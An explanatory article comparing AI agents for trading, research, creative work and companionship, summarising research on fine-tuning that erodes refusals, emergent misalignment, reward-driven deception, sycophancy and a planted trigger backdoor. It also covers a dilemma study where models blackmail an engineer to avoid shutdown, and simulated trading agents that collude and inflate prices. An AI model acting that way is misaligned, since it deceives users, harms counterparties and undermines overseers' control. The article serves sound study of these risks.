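# AI agents for trading, research, creative work and companionship: how their failures and safety requirements differ

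## What is a domain-specialised AI agent?

A domain-specialised AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal, and that a developer or user has adapted to one kind of work. Companies offer such agents to trade securities, do research, keep people company, and create text, images and music.

Most current agents depend on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, a language model only produces text, whereas an agent can also act. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and researchers, illustrates the difference with a restaurant booking. A text-producing application lists restaurants and free evenings, while an agent books the table and sends the invitations. A mistake by the application gives the user a bad list, but a mistake by the agent can leave the restaurant holding a table for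 the wrong night.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop of three steps: plan, act and observe the outcome. The model plans, but it cannot click, run or buy anything without a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory, instructions and limits. (Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the "harness", but in common usage "scaffold" includes it.) Suppose the model writes a line naming a tool, "place order", with a stock and an amount. The scaffold checks that this agent may use the tool, asks the user for approval if the settings require it, sends the order to the broker, and adds the broker's reply to the text that the model reads next.

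Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, includes only systems that can write to a computer and choose their own tools, so a companion that only talks would not qualify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, count digital companions such as Replika as agents, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives digital companions as an example of autonomous agents. The broader definition is more useful for comparing harms because sending a message is also an action, and a companion sends a great many messages to one person.

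### Four ways of fitting an agent to a job

The oldest way to specialise an agent is to train it on material from the domain. With a language model this usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as company filings for a financial agent or dialogues in one character's voice for a companion. The idea predates language models. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, learned from professionals' games as well as from playing itself. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, so it can also disturb behaviour the developer didn't mean to change, including safe behaviour.

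A developer can also specialise an agent by rewarding it for doing well on a measure from its domain. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and comes to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning. For a trading agent the obvious measure is profit, for a research agent accepted papers, and for a companion the time people spend chatting. Companies watch such figures. Sakana AI reports that a paper by its system The AI Scientist passed peer review for a workshop at a leading AI conference, and Digital Watch's *Meet the voice-first AI companion with personality* gives next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day, as a mark of success for the companion app Tolan. A measure can shape a product even if no model trains on it, because a team can keep whichever prompt or memory design scores better.

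The results a developer can reward depend on what a computer can check. Reid and colleagues argue that coding agents have progressed rapidly because a program can test code immediately, whereas a qualified lawyer has to assess legal work. Profit and minutes of chat are as easy to count as passed tests, but it is much harder to measure whether a trade was prudent or a conversation did someone good.

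Giving a general assistant tools and permissions requires no model training. According to *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US brokerage Robinhood, users of the coding agent Claude Code enter one command, and users of ChatGPT or Grok paste a link into their settings. The assistant can then read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, positions and order history, and can place orders in one dedicated account. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, conclude from cases like this that evaluators should assess the deployment rather than the model. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

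The last way to specialise an agent is to place it in a setting and give it a persona. Tolan, made by the company Portola, is an animated character that people talk to aloud. OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026) identifies the general model underneath as GPT‑5.1. According to Digital Watch, the software retrieves memories of the user, the character's traits and the tone of the conversation at every turn. Much of the character the user knows is therefore text that Portola's scaffold supplies to the model again each turn.

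### One model, four jobs

Tools and personas don't change the underlying model, so one general model can do all four jobs. It becomes a trading agent when connected to a brokerage and told to grow an account, a research agent when given a dataset and a place to run code, a creative agent when given an image tool and a brief, and a companion when given a name, a voice and a memory. Nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The index leaves out products built for a single domain, but the trading and companion examples fit the same pattern. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer chose among GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to run the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the profile of a single underlying model may "vary hugely" with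 its environment and scaffold.

One deployed product of each kind shows how much may happen without anyone's permission:

- **Trading: Robinhood Agents.** Robinhood (2026) has the customer approve every trade by default. A customer who switches this off lets the agent trade unasked, within the chosen strategy and limits and only with the money in its own account.
- **Research: Kosmos.** Given an objective and a dataset, this agent from Edison Scientific works for up to 12 hours and chooses its own analyses and reading. *Kosmos* (2025) puts an average run at 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, report that several biopharmaceutical companies use it.
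- **Creative work: ChatGPT.** No special product is necessary to draft an advertisement or draw a picture. In ordinary chat ChatGPT carries out one set of actions, here making the draft, and waits for the next request.
- **Companionship: Tolan.** It talks, and draws on what it remembers about the user. Nobody approves a sentence before the user hears it.

### Published schemes for classifying agents

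Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, *goal complexity* is the difficulty of the goals an agent can break down and pursue, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. *Efficacy* combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores 2 on both autonomy and efficacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 on both. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 on both but is less general than either chat model.

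Trading does not fit neatly into the efficacy scale. The scale has three environments: simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) and physical (it handles tangible objects). An order sent directly to an exchange fits none of these, although it involves real money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could refine it.

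Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases how closely an agent should be monitored as it runs on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and its "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do, such as chaining tools or remembering past sessions. Financial transactions and sent communications count as irreversible. Work that affects a person's health, safety or wellbeing is rated high-stakes, while writing biographies, résumés and websites is rated low-stakes. By these criteria, a companion agent for a lonely person would need close monitoring even though it makes no financial transactions. The low rating for content makes sense for the user who requested it, but less clearly for a stranger whose face appears in it.

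Hsu and colleagues go into more detail, for finance only. They define five tiers of autonomy and twelve classes of action, ordered mainly by how hard each action is to reverse. A draft for a person is fully reversible, a trade within a cancellation window is partly reversible, and a wire transfer is irreversible. Judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues move the deployment up an autonomy tier, regardless of its settings. This would apply to a Robinhood customer who taps "yes" to every trade.

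Other classification schemes cover the four kinds of agent less evenly. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's potential impact from 1, for read-only retrieval, to 10, for direct access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. It counts financial and operational harm, so a user's distress barely affects the score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts agents into seven types, with deep research agents under "autonomous agents" and algorithmic traders under "transaction/commerce agents". It has no type for creative work or companionship.

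### Five questions for comparing agents

Five questions, most of them adapted from these schemes, apply to all four kinds of agent.

1. **Who bears the harm?** It may be the user, a counterparty (whoever is on the other side of a deal), a third party with no part in the exchange, or the public. Hsu and colleagues come closest with "population scope", the range of parties that a system affects. Partnership on AI's "stakes" grade how serious a failure is and leave open who suffers it.
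2. **How fast does it arrive?** Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention speed of action as a possible addition to their scale. Reid and colleagues give the reason to care: agents run at machine speed, and a failure can spread before a person has time to step in.
3. **Can anyone undo it?** This is Partnership on AI's reversibility, which Hsu and colleagues turn into a graded list.
4. **Can anyone check the output?** The question comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's discussion of goal complexity. A tester can compare a summary with one that a person wrote. Long plans and trade-offs between competing values are far harder to judge.
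5. **Do outputs feed back into the agent's surroundings?** A feedback loop is a process in which an agent's output changes the conditions to which it, or others, respond next. The idea is already present in a 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reproduce: an agent acts so as to affect what it senses in the future. They also mention "empowerment", a measure from 0 to 1 of how far an agent can influence its own later inputs. That covers one agent and its own inputs. Roberts raises a wider possibility, that many customers' agents might move into or out of an asset together.

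### Four small errors

Suppose a Robinhood customer has switched approvals off and types "buy $200 of Ford stock", but the agent buys 200 shares. The seller gets the market price, and any loss falls on the customer, who is responsible for the agent's trades under Robinhood's terms. The purchase may be complete within seconds. She can sell the extra shares, but only at the price then available. She can easily check what the agent bought because her account shows what she owns. One order of this size will barely move the share price, if at all, but thousands of agents making the same mistake on the same morning might move it noticeably.

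Suppose that a research agent like Kosmos analyses a drug trial and reports the effect of the high dose as that of the low dose, so the figure is real but belongs to another group of patients. The company that commissioned the analysis is harmed first, perhaps months later, when its laboratory fails to reproduce the effect. If nobody catches the mistake, patients may be harmed too. Correcting the report takes a minute, but the company can't recover the laboratory time. Anyone with the data and the code can check the figure, provided they find the right line among tens of thousands. The mistake can also feed back into the run itself, because the agents inside Kosmos share a "world model", a record of findings that the system keeps updating, and a wrong dose in that record can shape the tasks of the next cycle.

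The third error is hard for the user to see. A café owner asks ChatGPT for a poster of a smiling barista, and the face closely resembles a real woman in another city. The owner has never met her, so he can inspect every detail of the picture and still miss the resemblance. She is the one with the grievance, although she has never used the product. Nothing happens to her until he publishes the poster, and he can prevent the problem by deleting the draft before then. Once the poster is online, he can take it down but cannot recall the copies, and a developer may train a later model on it.

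A companion agent's error may be a single sentence. Suppose a user mentions that a friend has not answered her for two days, and the companion replies that the friend clearly does not value her. The remark hurts the user and may harm the friend too, though probably little comes of it that evening. There is no transaction to cancel, and a gentler remark the next day will not undo the hurt or unsend anything she has written to the friend. Nobody else heard the exchange, and even someone with a full transcript would have to ask the friend whether the remark was true. If the scaffold stores the remark, it can come up again in later conversations. The user may also turn colder towards her friend, get a colder answer, and have more to tell the companion the next day.

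## Does training a model for one job weaken its safety?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the developer has no harmful intent and the training data are harmless. Since 2023, researchers have found that a fine-tuned model may refuse fewer dangerous requests, give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning, or learn any bad behavior that its new task rewards. The size of the effect varies widely with the data, the model and the test, and developers can prevent some of it.

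### Harmless data can erode refusals

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, such as how to carry out a robbery. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether customising a model with further training (fine-tuning) weakens those refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The increases with Dolly were slightly smaller. Deliberately removing the refusals takes far less data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples,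 for under $0.20, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, using only harmless data and, in most runs, 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, while its versions with weakened refusals complied with 34% to 84%.

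Training on general instructions weakened refusals most often. Alpaca weakened them in all 21 of the main versions trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, although the maths problems raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. One plausible reason is that models learn from general instructions to answer almost any request directly, but learn a narrower task from exam questions.

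A developer with exam-like data still can't assume that refusals will hold, and can only find out by testing the finished model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after training on the same maths problems that did it no harm in Cao and colleagues' runs. Training settings may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, and in Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed could shift compliance by up to 26 points.

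Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. Cao and colleagues checked for one sort of forgetting with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a request is harmful. They fitted the probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, so the models still carried the information that a request was harmful. This included one version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk. Versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of it there, and the others kept 87%.

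This result favours repairs that restore the model's refusals without changing its knowledge. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, from the original model and writing it into the fine-tuned model's weights. *RefusalGuard* protects the corresponding structure during fine-tuning, and reports much better refusals with competitive maths scores. An older remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, the rate of worst-grade answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Adding 1,000 examples did not lower the rate any further.

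### Narrowly bad data can produce broad misbehaviour

A model with weakened refusals does harm when a user asks for something harmful, but Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe models that do harm even when the user asks for nothing harmful. In experiments first reported in 2025, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which users asked for ordinary help and every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

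The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

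A company would have little reason to train a model on insecure code deliberately, but bad advice could easily get into its data. Turner and colleagues (2025), whose work Betley and colleagues summarise, fine-tuned models on three sets of bad advice, about medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A developer who trained a financial agent on transcripts of reckless advisers might therefore make it misaligned outside finance as well.

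Betley and colleagues' control experiments give the best clue to why the fault spreads. Models trained on secure code did not develop it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. The insecure code was identical with and without that request, so the difference must lie in what the exchange implies about the assistant. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the training makes the model imitate an assistant with bad intentions, which would give bad answers about husbands as well as about code. Base models, which have had no safety training, can develop the same fault, so a quirk of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

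Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The change on the training prompts overlapped considerably with the change on unrelated test questions. This fits the idea that narrow training pushes a model in a general direction, but it doesn't prove that the push causes the bad answers.

The usual safety test checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it could miss all this. Betley and colleagues' models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with such requests stopped refusing them, but malicious behavior did not spread to a comparable degree.

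There are several reasons not to read the 20% as a forecast for ordinary products:

- **Model size.** Betley and colleagues found the effect almost absent in weaker recent models. On the other hand, a summary of Turner and colleagues' paper from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes it as robust across model sizes, three model families and several training methods. Being small is no guarantee of safety.
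- **Amount and kind of bad data.** Every answer in the insecure-code set was flawed. A set of company records with a few bad entries is a much milder case. Most of the experiments also used synthetic data. One that used wrong answers written by people did find broad misalignment, but it was closely tied to incoherence.
- **Choice of questions.** Zhang and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions, so a different set would give a different rate.

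Ordinary testing may also understate the risk, because misalignment can depend on the format a question requires for its answer. When Betley and colleagues required answers as Python code, misaligned answers became more common in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed fine in plain conversation. A trading agent that writes its orders in a fixed format could likewise pass a test in chat and misbehave when trading.

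Stopping the training early doesn't solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested one model every ten steps and found no clear point at which it had learned the task but not the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned than others with the same success on the training data.

### Rewarding success can reward deception

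A developer can also start with acceptable data and reward the wrong thing. For example, a sales agent earns more if it exaggerates, at least until customers find out. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to succeed in a competitive market makes them less honest.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called "text feedback", they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for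 deception and other harms.

The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, with win rates up to 7.5 points above an even split. El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. Most of the harmful behaviours became more common, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the number of dead from 78 to 80.

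The table gives the share of outputs with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Task and problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

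El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from one model, Qwen, on the social media task, where its rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell on the same task. Dishonesty is also less closely linked to success than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's largest rise in misrepresentation, 57% under the simpler training method, came with almost no gain in sales. Populist rhetoric is a questionable measure of harm, since many honest candidates use it. The experiment is good evidence that an audience's approval can reward dishonesty, but weaker evidence that it will in any particular market. Even a small rise could matter in a product that writes millions of pitches.

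El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change might come from fine-tuning itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) addressed that possibility directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a study of the quality that companion companies most want. They trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the model's replies to be warmer while aiming to keep the content. The data set was small, with 1,617 conversations according to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

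The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with checkable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it. Agreeing at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy, and deployed chatbots do it too.

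Ibrahim and colleagues then trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before and, with one exception, kept their scores on general knowledge and maths, so they would have passed standard tests. Instructing two of the models to be warm, with no training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

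Training didn't reward the warm models for being wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing tends to come with a reluctance to contradict people, and that a model trained on warm language also learns that reluctance. If so, a companion developer can't treat friendliness as only a matter of style. The result doesn't show that warmth and accuracy are incompatible, though, because the training replies were rewritten for tone and not selected for kindly telling sad users that they were mistaken.

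### The case for narrow agents

Most of these experiments test models as general chatbots, but many specialised agents have much less freedom. An agent that summarises company filings only needs to read documents and write to one folder. Its scaffold can block everything else, so a model willing to explain bank robbery may never get the chance. Fine-tuning can't remove limits like this, or like Robinhood's dedicated account for agents, because they are outside the model.

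A narrow job is also easier to test. The developer of a filing summariser can collect several hundred real filings, have accountants write the correct summaries, and repeat the test after every round of training. No one can do that for everything people ask a general assistant. But the tests must also cover behaviour the developer doesn't expect. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request ended with three chosen words. Its answers received the worst grade on 4.2% of harmful requests without those words and 63.3% with them. Planting such a trigger deliberately takes a malicious trainer, but answer format affects emergent misalignment, so a developer could create a milder version of the same problem by accident.

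Specialists can also audit a small set of training data. A security engineer would probably have spotted the flaws in Betley and colleagues' code, and a financial adviser would recognise reckless advice. Automatic filters are less dependable. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 openly harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues tested, although GPT-4 with a suitable prompt flagged all of them. Neither kind of audit helps with data like Alpaca, which weakens refusals without containing anything objectionable.

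The argument for narrow agents is strongest where someone can list the permitted actions in advance. It works well for an agent that reads filings, fairly well for one that trades within fixed limits, and less well for a research agent that writes and runs its own code. It is weakest for a companion, whose only action is to talk, because no list of permitted sentences could rule out everything that might hurt a particular user at a particular time.

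### Which safety training carries over to a new job

Developers of general models can't foresee every job, so they need safety training that also works in situations it didn't cover. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied this with fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it can blackmail him to prevent this. In 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him.

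*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour of the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their training: nearly all their safety training was chat without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to agents that could act. On this account, a developer can weaken a model's safety by giving it tools and a job that its safety training never included, even without fine-tuning.

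Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like the test. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement with far less data from examples in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

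Training that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits, so it could make a model look safer than it was. Training on the advice examples reduced it in both. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. In one experiment it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

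In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that giving a general model a new persona can weaken the effect of its safety training, at least in that model. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks designed to make the model harmless. It is less clear whether the benefits would survive months of reward for profit or for time spent chatting, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly chosen reward.

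Other results on training with documents are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same safety fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In realistic tests, whether the documents had described good or bad AIs made little difference. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, any of which may explain the disagreement.

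Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warns that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

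## Can trading agents collude or manipulate prices without being told to?

In simulated markets, trading agents can collude and manipulate prices without being told to. Agents rewarded only for profit have learned to avoid competing with each other, to inflate a price and sell near the top, and to sway other traders with slanted posts. Researchers don't know whether this also happens on real exchanges, partly because they can't see which traders use which algorithms.

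The best-studied of these behaviours is tacit collusion, in which traders or sellers keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

### A market small enough to work by hand

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with four kinds of participant:

- *Informed speculators* know exactly what the asset is worth. The main experiments have two, both of them learning algorithms.
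- *Noise traders* buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth, such as needing cash.
- *Information-insensitive investors* ignore news about the asset. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, as some people who trade from price charts do.
- A *market maker* sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, without knowing who sent what.

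Each period, speculators trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. A speculator who buys *x* units earns *x* times the difference between the asset's value and its price. But buying pushes the price up (the order's price impact), so each speculator's order reduces the profit per unit for both.

Suppose there is no noise, and two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price. Each unit either of them buys raises the price by $1. If they buy *X* units in total, a speculator who buys *x* of them earns *x*(12 − *X*) dollars. The table shows one speculator's profit when each can buy either 3 or 4 units.

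| | Other trader buys 3 | Other trader buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| Buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Buying 4 earns a trader more than buying 3, whatever the other trader does. Two traders who meet only once will therefore both buy 4 and earn $16 each, which is the competitive benchmark. A cartel that chose both orders together would buy 3 for each trader, and each would earn $18.

Meeting repeatedly changes the calculation. A trader who defects from the cartel gains $2 once, but if the other trader then buys 4 for ever, the defector loses $2 in every later period. How much those losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, the present worth of a dollar that arrives one period later. The losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least $2 when δ is at least 0.5. So two traders who are patient enough can sustain restraint by the threat of lasting punishment. (If they can trade any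 amount, the best defection is 4.5 units and the threshold rises to about 0.53.)

Human traders usually have to communicate with each other to collude. Dou and colleagues tested whether algorithms that couldn't communicate would also collude.

### How the algorithms learn

Their speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table of scores, Q(s,a), for taking action *a* in state *s*. The action is one of 15 order sizes. The state consists of the last period's price, the last period's asset value and the current value. Rounded to a grid, these make 3,100 states and 46,500 scores. After every trade the algorithm updates one score:

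Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here *r* is the profit just made and *s′* is the state that follows. max Q(s′,a′) is the highest score of any action *a′* in that state, so it estimates what the algorithm can earn from then on. The discount factor, γ, is 0.95 in the main experiments. α is the weight on the newest experience. Dou and colleagues call it the forgetting rate, because a high α makes old experience fade quickly, and they usually set it at 0.01.

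Suppose an order has a score of 100, the trade earns 5, and the best score in the next state is also 100. The bracket equals 5 + 0.95 × 100 = 100, so the score doesn't change. If bad luck turns the profit into a loss of 195, the bracket equals −100, and the score drops to 98 with α at 0.01 or to 80 with α at 0.1.

The algorithm usually picks the order with the highest score. Sometimes it tries one at random, but it does this less often as training goes on. Nothing in the table represents the other speculator.

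Dou and colleagues measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and cartel profits that the speculators captured. With little noise, this share averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Similarly, capturing three-quarters of the gap in the hand-worked market would give each trader $17.50, or 9% more than the competitive profit of $16.

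In those runs, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 in total. Most of that loss is the ordinary cost of trading against someone better informed, since competing speculators would still have taken about 98, based on the 10% figure. Collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, which affects people who never traded with the speculators.

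### Punishment when noise is low

When there is little noise and there are many information-insensitive investors, the price is a good guide to how much the speculators have traded. Trained speculators traded cautiously as long as the last price was modest for the asset's value, and aggressively after a price too far from normal. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The aggressive trading works like the punishment in the hand-worked market, but it is temporary.

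Dou and colleagues checked this by interfering with trained speculators. When they forced one to trade aggressively for a single period, it earned more and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They also disturbed the price with bursts of noise trading. A tiny burst drew no response, while bursts equal to 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a speculator's average order all drew about the same punishment, which had weakened a period later. The strongest evidence was that collusion fell to zero when they removed the last price from the algorithms' state. Lowering γ also reduced collusion, as one would expect if the threat of future losses sustained it.

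The algorithms arrive at this strategy without reasoning about rivals. In the early phase, when they choose orders mostly at random, aggressive orders score best. Both speculators therefore start by competing, which lowers the scores associated with high-impact prices. Placing an aggressive order after a modest price leads back to those low scores, so the score for that order slowly falls too. Eventually it drops below the score of a cautious order, which the algorithm has rarely updated. Both speculators then switch to cautious orders, and the higher profits reinforce the switch.

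### Unlucky trades when noise is high

Heavy noise trading hides the speculators' orders, and punishment stops working because traders can no longer tell from a price who caused it. Yet profits in the noisiest markets were again well above the competitive level. Collusion was weakest at intermediate levels of noise.

In noisy markets, collusion arises because the algorithms learn unevenly from good and bad luck. An aggressive order wins or loses more than a cautious one when noise traders move the price. After a heavy loss, the algorithm gives the order a low score and stops choosing it, so it never finds out that the loss was bad luck. After a lucky gain, it keeps choosing the order and later results bring the score back down, so only the errors caused by bad luck last. Dou and colleagues call this early discarding of aggressive orders "over-pruning", and it leaves both speculators trading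 as cautiously as members of a cartel.

Here, when one speculator was forced to defect, it earned more for one period, the other speculator didn't react, and the defector then went back to its cautious order. Patience made almost no difference, while a higher forgetting rate increased profits. In markets with few information-insensitive investors, collusion arose only through over-pruning, whatever the level of noise, because the speculators need to hide what they know, which keeps the price uninformative.

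Dou and colleagues nickname the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning route "artificial stupidity". They count both as collusion because they define it by behaviour. Traders collude if their profits exceed the competitive level and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. That definition is loose for over-pruning, because only a mistaken table of scores keeps those traders from competing.

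A better learner should be able to exploit the mistake, and in the noisy market a speculator with a low forgetting rate did gain when its rival's was high. Dou and colleagues reply that if one firm upgraded, the rest would follow until little profit was left. When the algorithms chose their own forgetting rates, the speculators could settle together on high ones. Collusion may be less stable than this suggests, because a new firm with no share in the existing profits has little reason not to upgrade.

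### Planning agents that create bubbles

Those speculators react to the last period. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, adds a planning module to the algorithms, which estimates how today's trades will change later opportunities. The market it describes includes trend followers, who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited funds.

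For illustration, suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. The planning speculators buy together and push the price to $108. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $112. The speculators then sell to them as the price falls back towards $104. The same scheme works downwards, with speculators selling first and buying back at a lower price.

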